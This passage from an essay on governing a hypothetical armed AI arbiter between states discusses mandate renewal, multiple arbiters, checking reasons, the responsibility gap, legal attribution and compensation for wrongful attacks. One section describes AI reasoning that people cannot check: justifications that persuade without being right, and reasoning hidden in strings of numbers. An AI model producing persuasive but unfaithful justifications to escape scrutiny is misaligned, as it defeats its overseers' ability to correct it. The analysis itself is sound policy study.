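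States can also disable an appeal court. Appointing judges to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body requires the consent of all members. The United States blocked appointments, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a case. A government that lost a trade dispute could then leave the ruling unresolved by appealing it. The International Court of Justice allows no appeals, but a state has ten years to request revision of a judgment if a decisive new fact emerges. A similar rule would suit an AI arbiter that had relied on a forgery.

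If the arbiter's mandate had an expiry date, it would end unless its members renewed it. Those who wanted to keep the arbiter would have to win the vote, whereas usually those who want reform must do so. The sanctions that the Security Council imposed on Iraq in 1990 had no expiry date, so any permanent member could keep them in place by vetoing their removal, and most lasted until 2003. With a ten-year mandate, a fault that arose at a random point would last five years on average if members always noticed it at renewal.

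An expiry date also gives leverage to every state that can veto renewal. In the 1990s, a small United Nations force watched Macedonia's borders to keep the Yugoslav wars from spreading there, and many diplomats considered it a success. In February 1999, a few weeks after Macedonia recognised Taiwan, China vetoed the force's renewal, saying that the situation had stabilised. A known end date would also bring back the commitment problem between A and B, since B might attack before the mandate ended. Members could reduce this danger by voting in the fifth year on whether to continue past the tenth, so that nobody ever faced an imminent end. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a 25-year term, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

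Several independent arbiters would reduce ordinary errors without making humans the judges. If three arbiters are each wrong 5 per cent of the time and decide by majority, their decision will be wrong about 0.7 per cent of the time. If they share a false belief that misleads all of them in 2 per cent of cases, the figure rises to about 2.7 per cent. Separate arbiters can also disagree about the law. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test than the International Court of Justice for deciding when a state is responsible for an armed group's acts, and in 2007 the International Court refused to follow it. Courts can tolerate such a disagreement, but armed arbiters might fight over it, so it would be safer to keep the weapons locked unless at least two arbiters agree to release them.

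### Reasons that people cannot follow

Votes and appeals depend on people being able to judge the arbiter's ruling. People can check some conclusions that they could never have reached themselves. If the arbiter says that B has hidden a launcher in a particular tunnel, inspectors can go and look. But nobody can test a claim that B will attack within three years unless it disarms now, because a disarmed B will not attack whether or not the arbiter was right. Governments could therefore forbid the arbiter from using force based on a prediction alone.

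If the arbiter gives reasons for a ruling, the losing state can more easily find a misread document or a false assumption. In 2001 a Security Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, and governments froze his assets without showing him the evidence. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the European Union's measure against him, largely because he had had no real chance to answer the accusations. The Security Council created an ombudsperson the next year to review such listings, and the committee removed his name in 2012. If the arbiter condemned a state on secret evidence, that state would need at least as much protection.

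Reasons are easier to check if the arbiter sets them out in separate steps. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe argument graphs, which link each legal conclusion to the arguments supporting it. Researchers have used them to analyse American trade secrets law and the ownership of wild animals. But reviewers can still miss a false step in a long argument. If one of a ruling's 1,000 steps is false and they only have time to check 50 at random, they have a 5 per cent chance of finding it. Other AI systems could check every step, but the governments would then have to trust those systems.

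The stated reasons may also have little to do with the decision, as Deeks and Hollis found with language models. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi write that training on human approval can make a model better at convincing people it is right without making it right more often. They warn that a sufficiently skilled legal reasoner might produce justifications whose flaws nobody could detect. Some experimental models also do their intermediate reasoning in strings of numbers, leaving no text to read. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that human judges' published opinions often leave out parts of the reasoning too. A government can still usually guess what a human judge would find tempting or embarrassing, but it might not be able to do this with a superintelligent arbiter.

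### The responsibility gap

If an arbiter attacks the wrong state, people will want to know whom to blame. In "The Responsibility Gap" (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they could control what it did. But a machine that keeps learning may do things that neither could have predicted. He concluded that nobody then has enough control to deserve the blame, and that society has to either give up such machines or accept the gap.

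Robert Sparrow applied this to war in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombing soldiers who had clearly tried to surrender. The programmers might have warned that the system could choose its own targets, the commander could not have predicted its choice, and punishing the machine would mean nothing unless it could suffer. Since a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each killing, Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

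Critics have disputed both the responsibility gap and the conclusion drawn from it. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in "Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare" (2015) that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine did. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in "Just War and Robots' Killings" (2016) that the moral question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, so using one is not necessarily wrong even if nobody is to blame for a death it causes.

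The leaders of A and B could sign a declaration of the kind Champagne and Tonkens describe, which might make them more careful about what they approved. The declaration would be much less useful 50 years later, when the signatories were dead and their successors could not change the arbiter. Simpson and Müller's answer is more useful for an arbiter, but it depends on a known failure rate, which a new arbiter would not have.

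Blame and compensation are also separate matters. A government can owe money for an accident that was nobody's fault, so the law could compensate a victim without settling the philosophical problem of who is to blame. The threat of having to pay would probably be less effective at preventing mistakes than at compensating victims. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that liability restrains governments less than private firms, for reasons that include legal immunity, pardons and unequal resources.

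### Whose act was it?

International law attributes acts to states under rules that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out in 2001. A state is responsible for the acts of its organs, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. It is also responsible for the acts of people who follow its instructions or are under its direction or control, and for conduct that it later adopts as its own. Responsibility does not generally depend on whether anyone intended harm.

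Maas and Olasunkanmi want states to be legally responsible for the treaty-following AI agents they deploy. Otherwise, a gap in the law could let a state escape responsibility by saying that its agent had broken the treaty and the state had not. They advise against making agents legal persons under international law, because that would blur the state's responsibility. A state could instead be held responsible because the agent depends completely on the state's computing power, or because the state instructs the agent and can halt it. The treaty could also explicitly make states responsible for their agents.

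Some lawyers object that the present rules do not cover machines, because the Commission's commentary says that an act of state must involve some action or omission by a human being. Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that deploying and instructing the agent is enough to count as "some" human action. This seems right for a state's own agents, and it gives governments a reason to supervise them.

Maas and Olasunkanmi's approach works badly for an enforcing arbiter because it relies partly on the deploying state's ability to stop its agent at once, a power the arbiter's founders would deliberately deny to any one state. A state could also supply most of the arbiter's chips, electricity and weapons without being legally responsible for its attacks. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels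 but was not responsible for their violations of the laws of war, because it had not controlled the particular operations in which they occurred. The arbiter's host would still have a duty of due diligence to prevent serious harm to other states from its territory, but that duty would mean little if the host could not control the arbiter.

The founders could place the arbiter inside an international organisation, which can be a legal person. The International Court of Justice confirmed this for the United Nations in 1949, in a case that arose from the murder of its mediator in Palestine, Folke Bernadotte. The Court defined an agent of the organisation as any person through whom it acts. In 2011 the International Law Commission published articles on the responsibility of international organisations, which also include an "entity" in the definition of an agent. Under these articles, an organisation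 answers for its agents even when they exceed their instructions. The organisation that ran the arbiter could therefore owe reparation for a wrongful attack.

Member states generally would not be responsible for what the organisation does, because the 2011 articles do not make them responsible through membership alone. A member is responsible if it has accepted responsibility, led the victim to rely on its responsibility, or used the organisation to evade its own obligations. A and B could therefore create an arbiter, benefit from its protection and leave its debts to an organisation with no money. To prevent this, the founding treaty would have to state expressly that they are liable.

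### Judgments that nobody enforces

A clear ruling on responsibility may still bring the victim nothing. In the Nicaragua case, the Court also held that the United States had unlawfully used force, including by laying mines in Nicaraguan waters, and that it owed reparation. The United States had already withdrawn from the proceedings after losing an argument about jurisdiction. The United Nations Charter lets a state take an unpaid judgment to the Security Council, but when Nicaragua did so in 1986, the United States vetoed the resolution. The General Assembly called for compliance but could not compel it. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, which had better relations with the United States, dropped the case, and the United States never paid.

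An enforcing arbiter could have collected that debt, which is a good argument for having one. But a debt owed by the enforcer itself would be harder to collect than one owed by the United States. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts so that a host government or an unhappy member cannot control them through lawsuits. An arbiter would need the same protection, because every state that lost a case might otherwise sue it in its own courts.

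Legal immunity can limit what victims recover, as it did after the Srebrenica massacre. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces overran Srebrenica, a United Nations safe area guarded by Dutch peacekeepers, and killed about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys. Relatives sued both the United Nations and the Netherlands. The Dutch Supreme Court held in 2012 that the United Nations was immune, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected a challenge the next year. The Netherlands was not immune, and in 2019 the Supreme Court held it liable for 10 per cent of the damage from the deaths of about 350 men whom the peacekeepers had sent out of their compound. The relatives could recover something because the soldiers belonged to a national army. An arbiter's drones might not belong to one, in which case their victims might have no state to sue.

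In October 2010 cholera broke out in Haiti, downstream from a base of Nepalese peacekeepers with poor sanitation, and it killed about 10,000 people. The United Nations ruled in 2013 that the victims' claims were "not receivable", and American courts upheld its immunity. A 1946 treaty requires the organisation to offer some other way of settling private claims, and its agreement with Haiti provided for a claims commission, but nobody set one up. In 2016 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised and announced a plan worth about 400 million dollars. The plan depended on voluntary contributions, and governments gave only a small part of the money.

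### Compensation for a wrongful attack

These cases suggest that an arbiter's founders should arrange compensation for victims before giving it any weapons. They would need a separate human tribunal, since the arbiter could not credibly judge its own attacks, and the arbiter could have no immunity before that tribunal. They could also make the founding states liable without proof of fault. A 1972 convention makes states liable in this way for damage their space objects cause on the ground. After the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had claimed.

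A mistaken attack could cost far more than that. Suppose it would cause 300 billion dollars of damage and has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year. The expected loss is only 300 million dollars a year, which rich countries could easily afford. But if they paid only that amount into a fund, it would hold 3 billion dollars after ten years, or 1 per cent of what the victim needed. The members would have to guarantee the rest. They could adapt the escrow arrangement that Patell and Guest describe so that the tribunal could award the deposit to the victim. Patell and Guest suggest increasing such deposits as the depositing country's economy grows.

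How the members divide the bill would affect how they use their keys. If states had to pay for wrongful attacks they failed to stop, but paid nothing for blocking rightful ones, they would vote to stop attacks too readily. Fixed shares based on national income would avoid this. A state that gained territory from a wrongful ruling should also have to return it, although the arbiter might be the only power that could force it to.

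Large claims schemes can work when they have a source of funding. After Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, the Security Council created a commission that paid out 52.4 billion dollars, mostly from a share of Iraq's oil revenue, and made its last payment in 2022. An arbiter would have no such revenue. The commission also let United Nations bodies file claims for people who had no government to do it for them, many of them Palestinians. The survivors of a state that an arbiter had destroyed by mistake would need the same arrangement.
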